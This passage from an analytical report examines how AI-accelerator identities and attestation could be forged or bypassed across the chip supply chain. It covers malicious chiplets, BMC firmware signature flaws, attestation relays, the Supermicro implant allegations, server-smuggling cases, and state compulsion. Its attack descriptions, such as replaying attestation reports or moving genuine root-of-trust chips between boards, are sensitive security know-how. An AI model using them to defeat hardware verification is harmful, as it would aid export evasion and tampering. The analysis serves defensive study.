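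Genuine dies are more practical substitutes, especially cheap rejects from the same production. Alpay and Alpay's measurements might reveal a different kind of GPU behind a B200 identity, but they would not detect another working B200 die because they identify only the class of hardware.

Smaller dies are easier to counterfeit. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplet Security Risks Underestimated*, Scott Best of Rambus says that someone could affordably reverse-engineer some chiplets, or remake them with malicious functions, because they are much smaller than traditional large chips. If a small security or I/O die held the key or controlled access to it, that die would be a more realistic target than the compute die.

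Memory is another possible target. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its high-bandwidth memory unprotected, while Nvidia's Blackwell B100 encrypts it. A malicious memory stack in an H100 might read or change a customer's data. It couldn't clone the GPU's identity if the device key stays in the compute die. But if the GPU measures its firmware and then runs it from that memory, the stack could change the firmware after the measurement, making the attestation false.

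Nvidia's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, excludes attackers who open the package to probe this memory. Doing so is difficult and likely to ruin the chip, but a packaging house can reach the parts before the package is sealed.

Attestation covers some of the memory's configuration. On certain Hopper GPUs, Nvidia can burn fuses that permanently turn off faulty memory channels, which changes the physical measurements that a verifier checks. But a malicious memory stack that worked normally with the existing fuse settings might not change those measurements.

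### Malicious chiplets and interposers

The best-known chiplet attack is a simulation. *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems* (2022) simulated a malicious chiplet that changed memory outside its own address space. The chiplet exploited cache coherence, the system of messages that keeps copies of the same data consistent across a package.

In the attack Williams and colleagues describe, a malicious chiplet watches traffic to find a target address and requests exclusive ownership of it, which makes the other chiplets discard their copies. It then collects their acknowledgments and writes false data to main memory. Ordinary memory permissions don't prevent this because the coherence system doesn't enforce them. An accelerator might be similarly exposed if its root of trust kept firmware or measurements in memory shared with other dies.

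An attacker could also target the interposer's wires. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) describes them as a particular concern because designers divide chiplets by function, so the signals between chiplets may carry valuable data. A vendor can keep the device key off these wires by using it only inside the die that stores it.

Shayan, Basu and Karri (2020), in *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration*, propose using chiplets that do the same job with different designs, so that differences between them can expose a malicious circuit. They built a prototype on a Xilinx FPGA with an interposer, using a small processor, a signal-processing circuit and an AES circuit. The method would be expensive for an accelerator because the vendor would have to design a second compute die to check the first.

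Williams and colleagues would instead put the root of trust in an active interposer, which contains transistors as well as wires. The interposer can use an old process, such as 65 nanometers, so a trusted domestic factory could make it. Circuits in the interposer would check each chiplet's memory requests against that chiplet's permissions. For a 64-core processor, the review reports an average slowdown of about 4 percent.

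This design would stop one chiplet from impersonating another on the interposer's network. But if the interposer also held the device key, a packaging house could again pair a genuine key with other compute dies. Some AI accelerators already use active interposers. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI350X Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) identifies the MI350X's I/O die as an active interposer, though that doesn't make it a root of trust.

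### Authentication between dies

In mutual authentication, each die checks the other's identity, so every die needs its own key and certificate. TechWorks' *Securing the Silicon Supply Chain* (2026), an article from Siemens, argues that each die should be able to prove its origin before packaging. Siemens sells chip-design tools for this purpose.

Certificates would also need to record which dies are in each package. The linked certificates described in Semiconductor Engineering would do this and, where there is a root of trust, tie the package's identifier to the die's key. But the OSAT would sign the package certificate, so it would be vouching for its own work. Several experts told the magazine that assembly sites lag behind wafer factories in tracking parts. Markings on stacked dies may be unreadable, so inspectors would have to rely on electronic identifiers.

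Existing standards don't guarantee this kind of authentication. SPDM, a standard for checking the identity and firmware of hardware components, requires a device to report its protocol version and capabilities and to agree on algorithms, but it makes support for certificates, challenges and measurements optional. Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation*, which documents an AMD Alveo card, lists a command for reading measurements but none for getting a certificate or sending a challenge.

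A device can also use SPDM without its dies authenticating one another. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's driver uses SPDM to set up a protected session with the H100 GPU. That session protects communication between the computer and the GPU, not between parts of the package.

TechWorks says that industry standards for links between dies, such as UCIe, are starting to include authentication. UCIe's management features are optional, though, so a link can probably comply with the standard without authenticating the die at the other end. UCIe would also have no direct effect on the B200, whose two dies use Nvidia's own link, NV-HBI.

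Even if two dies authenticate each other at startup, an altered interposer might change later messages. Protecting every message would require very fast circuits. For example, AMD (2024) gives a speed of 2.1 terabytes a second for the interface between the MI300X's GPU and I/O dies.

Several recent designs try to authenticate the chiplets in a package without exposing the chiplets' secrets to the integrator. *SAFE-SiP* (2025) uses multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs to each other. In tests on five benchmark designs, it added little area, power or delay, but it relies on a central hub. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) spreads the check across several chiplets so that no single one has to be trusted.

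### Fingerprints of the wiring

A package can also have a fingerprint based on the time signals take to travel between its dies. Deric and Holcomb proposed this in *Know Time to Die* (2022) to detect swapped dies and tampering. Their smallest difference between devices was 686 picoseconds, more than five times the largest variation within one device (124 picoseconds), according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Delay Based PUF for Chiplets to Verify System Integrity*. The idea has led to a patent, granted in June 2026 (MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects*, 2026).

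Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026), in *InterPUF*, simulated a related scheme in which circuits in the interposer send signals along two similar routes and record which arrives first. Many such comparisons produce a 256-bit fingerprint, and each chiplet's identity is tied to it at enrollment. The scheme increases area by 0.23 percent and power use by 0.072 percent. In the simulation, the fingerprints were 98 percent reliable.

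InterPUF needs an interposer with reconfigurable wiring, which is still mostly a research technology. It also assumes trusted enrollment and excludes chiplets that are malicious by design. The enrollment assumption matters most here, because if a die is swapped before its fingerprint is recorded, the wrong die will pass as genuine. These methods are therefore better at detecting changes made after packaging than fraud by the packaging house.

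### X-ray and electrical inspection

X-rays can show the inside of an unopened package. Yahyaei and colleagues scanned an Nvidia P100, an older accelerator that TSMC packaged with CoWoS. Even at a resolution of 0.7 micrometers, they couldn't make out the wiring in the interposer directly beneath the microbumps.

Inspection on a production line would be less precise. The team simulated a production-line scanner with a resolution of about 7 micrometers. Their example guidelines call for wires to be at least three times the resolution apart, or 21 micrometers for that scanner. The scan might show a missing memory stack or a different pattern of bumps, but it would miss changes to fine wires and couldn't distinguish two genuine compute dies of the same design.

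Electrical inspection can find smaller changes. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) describes a method in which one die varies its power use at chosen frequencies and measures the effect on the voltage of the power network it shares with the other dies. An altered circuit or wire changes the response, even when inactive. The paper reports a test of the method on a real AMD FPGA with three programmable dies and high-bandwidth memory.

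The sensors could distinguish a design that used 129 wires between two dies from one that used 133, a change meant to imitate interposer tampering. They also detected a malicious version of an AES circuit in a neighboring die. The team made these changes by reprogramming the FPGA, not by altering the silicon. They reported statistical differences rather than a detection rate across many packages.

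ChipletQuake also needs measurements from a package known to be good. A vendor could get them by measuring some packages and then taking them apart to confirm that they contained the right dies and wiring. The vendor would then have to distinguish tampering from the normal variation between packages, which the experiment didn't measure.

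## What server board makers can change, and the Supermicro allegation

A packaged accelerator normally has its device key by the time it reaches a board maker, so the board maker can't easily give it a false one. But the board maker does control the server's firmware, management computer and serial numbers, which are usually what a customer or inspector sees first. Bloomberg's reports on Supermicro, the best-known accusation about tampered servers, allege that chips and code were hidden on the boards. In two recent US smuggling cases, prosecutors describe people changing labels.

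### What a board maker handles

A server board has several flash memory chips that hold startup firmware. Whoever loads them at the factory can install altered firmware as easily as the official version. Whether the server runs the altered firmware depends on the signature checks at startup.

One flash chip usually belongs to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that keeps running when the rest of the server is off. Operators use it to restart the server, update its firmware and reinstall its operating system remotely. An attacker who controls the BMC can do the same, even after the owner erases the disks.

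The maker also assigns each server's serial number, which typically appears on a printed label, in a small memory chip on the board and in the maker's sales records. None of these contains a secret, so a matching number is weak evidence that two records describe the same machine.

| Identity | Where it is | What a board maker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Labels on the server and its box | Print it again or move it |
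| Electronic serial number | A memory chip on the board | Write any number |
| Board-level cryptographic identity | A root-of-trust chip or TPM | Move a genuine chip to another board, or forge an identity if it can use one of Nvidia's facility-level signing authorities |
| Accelerator's identity | The GPU's fuses | Use it only through the GPU, unless it obtains the device key |

Nvidia designed the GPU's attestation to work even in a server that an attacker controls. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker may control the server's startup firmware and operating system, reach the GPU through the BMC, overwrite the GPU's own firmware and move GPUs between machines, but does not have the device key.

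A board maker can damage a chip's identity without being able to forge one. For example, the H100's public key is stored in a memory chip attached to the GPU. If someone overwrote it with another H100's public key and certificate data, the GPU would present a certificate for a device key it doesn't have, so its signatures would fail the check.

The server's administrator can also freely read and change the GPU's control registers when Nvidia's confidential-computing mode is off. With the mode on, Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100, and 99.78 percent returned zero. Another 1,042 returned other values, and the team called on Nvidia to explain what those registers do. They did not report finding a device key in these registers.

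### The external root-of-trust chip

Some Nvidia boards have a separate security chip called an external root of trust (eRoT). It checks another component's firmware and signs reports on that firmware with its own key. Gu and colleagues identify one such chip as Microchip's CEC1736.

Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* shows that one piece of equipment can have several identities. It describes the switch tray of the GB200, a rack system built around Blackwell GPUs. The tray has five eRoTs: one for the BMC, one for a programmable chip, one for the main processor's startup firmware and one for each of two switch chips. Each eRoT reports on its own firmware and on two flash memories that hold its component's firmware. A TPM reports separately on the operating system's startup programs and some settings.

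A board maker who wanted to run altered firmware might replace an eRoT with a chip that approves everything. The replacement would have no valid certificate because, according to Nvidia's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)*, Nvidia doesn't support anyone else's attestation certificates on these chips. A customer who requested an attestation report would notice the replacement, which might otherwise go undetected.

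The replacement would also be of little use against the GPU itself. According to an Nvidia engineer's forum post that Gu and colleagues cite, the eRoT, where there is one, comes first in the GPU's chain of startup checks. But permanent code inside the GPU checks the same firmware again, so the firmware would still be checked even if a false eRoT skipped its own check.

A genuine eRoT from a scrapped board would be more useful to a dishonest maker because its certificate is valid. The maker could solder it to another board and connect it to flash memory that holds official firmware, while the component starts from a different memory. If the design allowed this, the eRoT would report the official firmware it had read even though the component was running different firmware. At five eRoTs per tray, a factory that scrapped 100 switch trays would have up to 500 of these chips.

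### Reports that pass through the BMC

A customer doesn't normally communicate with an eRoT directly. On the switch tray, the BMC collects the eRoTs' signed reports and passes them on. It can't alter a report without invalidating the signature, but a compromised BMC could forward the request to a genuine eRoT in another tray and return that chip's report.

To catch this, the customer needs to know which eRoTs belong in which tray. The BMC supplies the list that links each eRoT to the component it protects, so the customer needs an independent record. That record would naturally come from the board maker, so it is useful for catching changes made after delivery but much less useful for catching changes made by the board maker.

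The customer should also choose the random number that goes into each report. In one of Nvidia's two interfaces for these reports, the number is optional, and the BMC generates one if the customer doesn't supply it. A compromised BMC could then reuse an earlier number and return an old report from before the firmware was altered. The TPM's reports don't pass through the BMC, so an attacker would have to deal with those separately.

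The same relay would work with a GPU's report, as TEE.fail demonstrated with a genuine GPU in another computer.

### Weak signature checks in management firmware

For years, some Supermicro BMCs accepted new firmware without checking a signature. The security company Eclypsium reported this in 2018, and Supermicro responded by adding signature checks. Researchers later found ways around them.

Nvidia's security researchers reported a flaw in those checks, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. That September, Binarly reported that the fix was incomplete (CVE-2025-7937) and described a second, similar flaw (CVE-2025-6198).

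Both flaws involve a table in the firmware file that lists the parts of the file the signature covers. An attacker could add a false table that pointed the BMC to an untouched copy of the official code. The signature would match, and the BMC would then install the attacker's code from elsewhere in the file. Binarly said the second flaw also bypassed the BMC's root of trust, a hardware feature that Supermicro had added to block unauthorized firmware.

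Supermicro released new BMC firmware for the affected boards and said it knew of no attacks that used the flaws. Exploiting them requires administrator access to the BMC, which a board maker already has. A board maker can also write to the flash memory directly, so the flaws are more useful to people who handle the server later, such as an integrator's staff or a previous tenant of a rented machine. Leaked firmware-signing keys would have a similar effect on the products that trust them.

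Other companies' BMCs have had serious flaws too. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed one in MegaRAC, BMC software from American Megatrends that several server makers use. The flaw let an attacker log in remotely without a password (CVE-2024-54085). American Megatrends issued a fix, which each server maker then had to include in its own updates. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its list of flaws that attackers had exploited.

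These findings show that attackers can change a server's firmware without adding hardware, but not that a manufacturer planted the flaws. None of the flaws exposes an accelerator's device key.

### Bloomberg's reports on Supermicro

In October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley alleged in Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* that operatives from a unit of the Chinese military had put chips on Supermicro server boards at subcontractors' factories in China. The chips, some about the size of a grain of rice, reportedly connected to the BMC and let attackers alter the server's software. Bloomberg wrote that almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon, and that 17 unnamed people had confirmed the tampering or other parts of the account.

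Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusually specific terms. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in its servers, and told Congress that its investigations contradicted the story. It suggested that the reporters might have confused the story with an earlier incident, in which Apple had found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. Amazon denied knowing of any malicious chips or modified hardware when it bought Elemental, the video company whose servers had contained the chips, according to Bloomberg.

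The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had no reason to doubt the assessments by Apple and Amazon, and the US Department of Homeland Security soon said the same. Neither agency announced an examination of the boards, so their statements are weaker evidence than a separate investigation would be. Dan Coats, then director of US national intelligence, said later that month that he had seen no evidence of the alleged tampering. Rob Joyce of the NSA said he could find nothing to support the claims and asked anyone with direct knowledge to come forward.

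Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second story days later. In it, Yossi Appleboum, a security executive, said he had found a manipulated network connector on a Supermicro server at a large American telecommunications company. He described a different kind of implant in a different place, so his account did not confirm the first story.

In December 2018, Supermicro told customers that an outside investigations firm, which Reuters identified as Nardello & Co., had found no malicious hardware on its boards. The firm tested current and older boards, including the type shown in Bloomberg's article and boards sold to Apple and Amazon. Although Supermicro hired the firm, the audit is still the closest thing to a public test of the allegation.

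The strength of the evidence from such an audit depends on how the auditors choose the boards. If 1 percent of all boards had an implant, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. An attacker who tampered only with boards for particular customers could easily escape a random sample, so it matters that the firm included boards sold to the companies in the story.

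Robertson and Riley returned to the subject in February 2021 with *The Long Hack*, which draws on interviews with more than 50 people, some of them named. It describes three main discoveries. The Pentagon allegedly found in 2010 that servers were sending information to China because of code hidden in their startup firmware. Intel allegedly found in 2014 that hackers had entered its network through a server that had downloaded malicious code from Supermicro's update site. The FBI allegedly warned companies in 2015 about an extra chip on Supermicro boards.

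Only the third of these involves an added chip. The other two describe malicious firmware or updates, the kind of attack that the documented BMC flaws make plausible. Supermicro called the article a collection of inaccurate allegations and said no government agency had ever told it about such an investigation. The NSA said it could not confirm the Pentagon incident.

Nobody has publicly produced one of the alleged chips, or a board containing one, for independent experts to examine, which is the main reason to treat the claim as unproven. Secret investigations could explain why none has appeared, but many people would have handled boards sold to almost 30 companies, and several of those companies had the skill and motive to look for the chips.

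### What working implants prove

Several people have shown that a small implant could do roughly what Bloomberg described. In December 2018, Trammell Hudson demonstrated one at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. His device sat on the connection between a Supermicro board's BMC and its flash memory. It changed the data as the BMC read it, which let him run his own commands there. The firmware in the flash memory stayed the same, so a technician who read it out would have found nothing wrong.

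Monta Elkins, another security researcher, soldered a chip about 5 millimeters square to the board of a Cisco firewall in 2019. When the firewall started, the chip imitated a technician at the console and created an administrator account. Elkins told Wired that his equipment and parts cost about $200.

Intelligence agencies have also built implants for servers. An NSA catalog that Der Spiegel published in 2013 lists one that used the JTAG debugging port on the processors of certain Dell servers. The NSA intercepted equipment or gained access to it later, so even this example isn't evidence of tampering at a factory.

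These demonstrations show that such an implant is technically possible, but not that anyone put one on a Supermicro board. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer whom Bloomberg quoted, said after publication that the story worried him because its details closely resembled theoretical examples he had given the reporter.

Even if the allegation were true, it would be about control of the server. An implant beside the BMC could alter firmware or redirect an attestation request, but it couldn't read a key that never leaves the GPU.

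### Dummy servers with real serial numbers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) sets out the allegations, which are unrelated to implants.

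A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes. To deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the company was supposed to be storing the real servers. Some of the replicas were in a warehouse that the manufacturer audited in August 2025.

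Prosecutors say some of the same dummies reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Prosecutors haven't said publicly whether the stickers came from the diverted servers or were copies.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The hair dryer details come from the charges, and reports of the plea don't show that he admitted each of them. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial is due in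 March 2027.

Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says that the company is not a defendant. Its board later announced that an independent investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an internal review in 2024 examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although the alleged scheme was already under way.

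The false identity in this case was the server's printed serial number. Nobody is accused of copying a device key or signing a false certificate. Liaw and Chang worked for a company that builds servers, but the alleged fraud needed no access to a production line. It relied on replicas and stickers because the inspectors were checking the outside of the machines.

A cryptographic check would have been much harder to pass. The dummies had no working GPUs, so they couldn't have signed an inspector's random number. The smugglers could have installed a small computer in each dummy to forward the number to the real server in China. If that server were 3,000 kilometers away, the answer would take at least 30 milliseconds to return, which a timed check could detect. The smugglers would have needed the device keys to answer locally.

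### GPUs relabeled as another brand

In a separate case from December 2025, prosecutors allege the opposite deception, in which smugglers put a false name on real GPUs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes allegations that people working for Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, replaced Nvidia labels with labels reading "SANDKYAN", the name of a fake company. Gong was charged with conspiring to smuggle goods.

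O'Neill (2025), a Commerce Department special agent, writes in *Criminal Complaint* that Gong hired so-called engineers to "test and inspect" goods in US warehouses, but that their real job was to change the labels. One of them told agents he had done this four or five times. In May 2025, agents, one of them undercover, watched people relabel GPUs at a New Jersey warehouse, and the government then detained the goods. The export papers allegedly described the shipments as adapters or controllers.

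A Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company have pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in a related case. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs using falsified shipping papers. Their pleas don't prove the relabeling allegations against Gong.

The SANDKYAN labels hid what the products were, and the stickers on the dummy servers hid where particular machines had gone. Relabeling doesn't change the device key or certificate, so a customs officer who could power up one of the GPUs and request its certificate would see that Nvidia had made it. But officers at a border usually have just a sealed box and a declaration, and they can't get the certificate from a GPU that has no power.

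## How geographic concentration and government compulsion affect trust

Every company in the supply chain also answers to a government. A test house that doesn't want to cheat its largest customer might still forge identities because a state ordered it to, or because an intelligence service had recruited one of its engineers. A state can apply that pressure most easily on its own territory, and most of the sites that handle accelerator identities are in Taiwan.

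### Where companies make accelerators in late 2026

TSMC makes almost all the leading accelerators sold outside China, including those of Nvidia, AMD and Google. The main exception is Huawei's Ascend line, which the Chinese foundry SMIC makes. TSMC puts its 2025 share of "Foundry 2.0" at 40 percent. That category also covers packaging, testing, mask-making and companies such as Intel that make their own designs, so the figure understates TSMC's share of accelerator production.

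TSMC's annual report lists nine wafer factories (fabs) in Taiwan and five abroad, although TSMC's website lists eleven in Taiwan. Of the foreign fabs, only the one in Arizona has a process advanced enough for a Blackwell GPU. It began volume production at 4 nanometers in late 2024, and a year later Nvidia and TSMC announced the first Blackwell wafer made there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*.

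TSMC is adding fabs in Arizona. It expects the second to reach volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of the company's October 2026 earnings call. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that equipment would start arriving at the third in September 2027 and that work on the fourth site had begun. TSMC has pledged $265 billion to Arizona in total, and a groundbreaking for the fifth phase was due on December 4, 2026 (*Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion*, The Korea Times, 2026).

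TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan, however. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced 13 new fabs and advanced packaging plants there over the next several years. In October he put the number for the rest of the world at five or six, so about seven in ten of the new plants will be in Taiwan.

Packaging is even more concentrated. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, reported in late 2025 that all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging plants were in Taiwan. By April 2026, TSMC had only begun early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant (Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026)). Its newest Taiwanese site is in Taibao, Chiayi county. Qin and Yang (2026), in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, describe the site as becoming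 one of the world's largest advanced packaging bases. One part was due to start production in 2026 and the other in 2027 (TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025)).

The main outside companies that package and test accelerators also do most of this work in Taiwan. ASE is based in Kaohsiung and its subsidiary SPIL in Taichung. King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) tests chips in Hsinchu and Miaoli, and in 2024 it agreed to sell its business in mainland China. None of them publishes its capacity for accelerators alone, so outsiders can't calculate exact shares.

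Southeast Asia and Mexico matter more for other stages. Malaysia's government estimates that the country does about 13 percent of the world's packaging and testing for chips of every kind. ASE has a large site in Penang, as does a joint venture that packages and tests AMD processors. China's Tongfu Microelectronics owns 85 percent of that venture, and it is unclear whether the site handles AMD's accelerators. In Singapore, Micron has been building a plant to package high-bandwidth memory. Amkor opened a packaging and test factory in Bac Ninh, Vietnam, in 2023. In Mexico, Foxconn has built a large factory in Guadalajara for boards with Blackwell GPUs. The GPUs normally have their identities before they arrive there.

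### What stays in Taiwan when Arizona makes the wafer

A Blackwell wafer from Arizona still has to go to Taiwan for packaging. The table follows one through production as of late 2026.

| Step | Where | What the site handles |
|---|---|---|
| Making the masks | Probably Taiwan | The full layout, with any secret shared by all chips |
| Making the wafer | Arizona | The key generator's transistors, and any extra dies |
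| Wafer sort | Not public | First test access, and any secrets or identifiers written to each die |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | The record of which dies are in which package |
| Final test | Almost certainly Taiwan | Fuses, test access and, for many vendors, the device key and certificate request |
| Signing the certificate | Not public | Use of the signing key |
| Boards and servers | Mexico, Taiwan, the United States and elsewhere | Firmware and serial numbers |

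If Nvidia provisions its GPUs at final test, moving wafer production to Arizona has moved almost none of the work that creates a chip's identity. If it writes keys or authentication secrets at wafer sort, some of that work could already happen in the United States.

Amkor is most likely to change this. In June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand advanced packaging and testing in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). TSMC will buy these services from Amkor (Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026)). Amkor's first Arizona plant will probably open in 2027 or 2028, and Amkor expects to finish a second phase by the end of 2029. The campus will do both wafer sort and final test.

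A US-made interposer would make less difference. GlobalFoundries plans to produce interposers for CoWoS in New York State from the first half of 2028, so that TSMC's customers can describe their chips as wholly American-made. The deal doesn't cover attaching the dies or testing the package (Tom's Hardware, *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*). Those are the steps where someone could swap a die or misuse a fuse writer.

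### Orders, recruitment and seizure

When a state lawfully orders a company to forge chip identities, it deals with the company's managers, who can make the evidence consistent. They could raise a signing quota, add production records for chips that don't exist and tell the auditors that nothing is wrong, while an ordinary insider would have to get around those controls. But lawyers and engineers also learn of the order, and the company may challenge it in court or quietly warn its customer.

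A state can covertly recruit people or break into networks in other countries because it needs nobody's consent to do so. China or the United States could recruit an engineer in Hsinchu or break into a network in Penang, but would get only what that engineer or network could reach. The theft of SIM keys from Gemalto, if it happened as the leaked documents describe, was an operation of this kind.

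The seizure of a site in a war would be impossible to hide, and a vendor could stop trusting certificates from it within hours. The data already held there would be a harder problem. An invader who captured a foundry would have the layouts of chips in use around the world, along with any HMAC or obfuscation key wired into them. If a captured test house had kept logs of injected device keys, the invader could clone chips sold years earlier.

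Remote shutdown would help only partly. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, could remotely disable TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan. That would stop production of new advanced wafers, but the invader could still test and provision the dies in stock if the signer kept working.

A company can also lose control of a site without a war. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China then barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and the Chinese unit told its staff to follow local managers. Nexperia warned customers that it could no longer guarantee the authenticity or quality of chips from its Chinese packaging plant. Nexperia mostly makes simple components without device keys, but a vendor that provisioned accelerators at such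 a plant would have lost control of the fuse writers, and perhaps a signer, within about two weeks.

### What the law permits

An order to hand over an existing key, which would allow cloning, differs legally from an order to certify a chip that doesn't exist. Laws on assisting the police or intelligence services usually cover handing over a key more clearly. None of the main statutes in Taiwan, Malaysia, China or the United States mentions forging a chip's identity.

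American law reaches furthest because the leading vendors are American. A US order to Nvidia could cover its root key, wherever the chips are made.

The US government has forced a company to surrender a key before. In 2013 a federal court ordered Lavabit, a small email company, to give the FBI the private key that protected its service. The owner complied after the court fined him for delay, then closed the company. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014, mainly because he had not raised his objections properly, so the ruling didn't settle whether the government could demand the key.

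The law is less settled on whether a government can compel a company to sign something new. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their work. Apple refused. The Justice Department suggested that it might demand Apple's source code and signing key instead, but dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone. Another magistrate judge had meanwhile refused a similar request in New York. An order to sign a certificate for a nonexistent chip would go further than either case, because the company would be signing a false statement.

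Intelligence agencies have a separate power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a temporary authority that Congress must keep renewing. As amended in 2024, it lets the government use secret orders to make a wide range of service providers help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. It clearly covers cloud companies. No public ruling has decided whether it covers chip vendors, or whether "assistance" could include issuing a false certificate.

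China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 has the broadest wording. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work in accordance with the law and to keep what they know of it secret. Article 17 lets intelligence officers requisition premises and install equipment there. This wording could cover forging a chip identity for an intelligence operation. Another article requires agencies to act lawfully and respect individual rights. Scholars disagree about how far the duty to help extends, but a company in mainland China would have little chance of resisting in court either way.

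The law probably matters more because of who owns a facility and the nationality of its staff than because of where the facility is, since mainland factories provision few of the leading foreign accelerators. For example, Beijing could pressure Tongfu over its site in Penang, or a Chinese citizen who works at a test house abroad. It is unclear whether Article 7 binds a foreign subsidiary.

Taiwan's Communication Security and Surveillance Act requires telecommunications and postal companies, but not chip factories, to help carry out authorized surveillance. Forging a device certificate might also be a crime in Taiwan, because the criminal code treats some electronic records as documents and punishes forgery with up to five years in prison.

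In an emergency, the president can issue a decree with the cabinet's approval, but it lapses unless the legislature confirms it within ten days. Such a decree could probably place a factory under state control. Whether it could lawfully require the factory to deceive a foreign customer is untested.

Taiwan's National Security Act sets a prison term of five to twelve years for stealing "core key technologies" for a foreign power, and the official list of these technologies includes chip processes of 14 nanometers and below. In August 2025 prosecutors used the act against former and current TSMC employees accused of taking 2-nanometer secrets to benefit a Japanese equipment maker. A vendor's device keys are not chip processes, so an engineer who copied them might face only ordinary trade-secret or computer-crime charges.

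In Malaysia, police searching a site under the Criminal Procedure Code can demand passwords and decryption codes. This power might cover a log of device keys, but it concerns access to existing data and does not obviously let police require a new certificate. The Communications and Multimedia Act imposes a general duty to assist the authorities, including on national security, but only on licensed communications companies. A test house would not normally need such a license.

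A 2018 Australian law is more explicit. It lets the government order companies to build new ways of helping investigators, and it covers makers of components for devices likely to be used in Australia. But it forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", and misusing a signing key for a whole product line would probably create one.

### Crypto AG and intercepted routers

The best-documented case of a state corrupting a security product at its source is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970. American cryptographers then supplied algorithms that looked strong but that the two agencies could break. The BND left in the 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

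The evidence is unusually good. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the story in February 2020, based on an internal CIA history and a German account. That November, a Swiss parliamentary committee reported that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and had itself benefited from the arrangement.

Crypto AG's factory was in a neutral country, and most of its staff did not know that its designs were compromised. Customers who inspected the production line would have seen workers building those designs as specified. An accelerator vendor could similarly design a weak key generator on purpose, and no control on TSMC or KYEC would prevent it. The Soviet Union and China never became Crypto AG customers because they suspected it had links to the West, and this protected them better than an inspection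 would have.

The NSA has also altered equipment after it left the factory. According to an internal document from June 2010, published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014, staff redirected shipments of servers and routers to a secret site, installed implants, resealed the boxes and sent them on. A photograph shows people opening a Cisco box. One implant, in equipment bound for Syria's state telecommunications company, connected back to the agency months later, according to the document. Cisco denied involvement and later offered to ship some sensitive customers' orders to decoy addresses.

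This method needed no cooperation from a manufacturer and worked on chosen targets. It would suit spying on one data center better than forging thousands of identities. However, accelerators cross more borders than most electronics, and several states could open the package when a die travels from Arizona to Taiwan and then to Mexico. Locking test access before each shipment, as Caliptra allows, limits what those states could do with the contents.

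### China's questions about the H20

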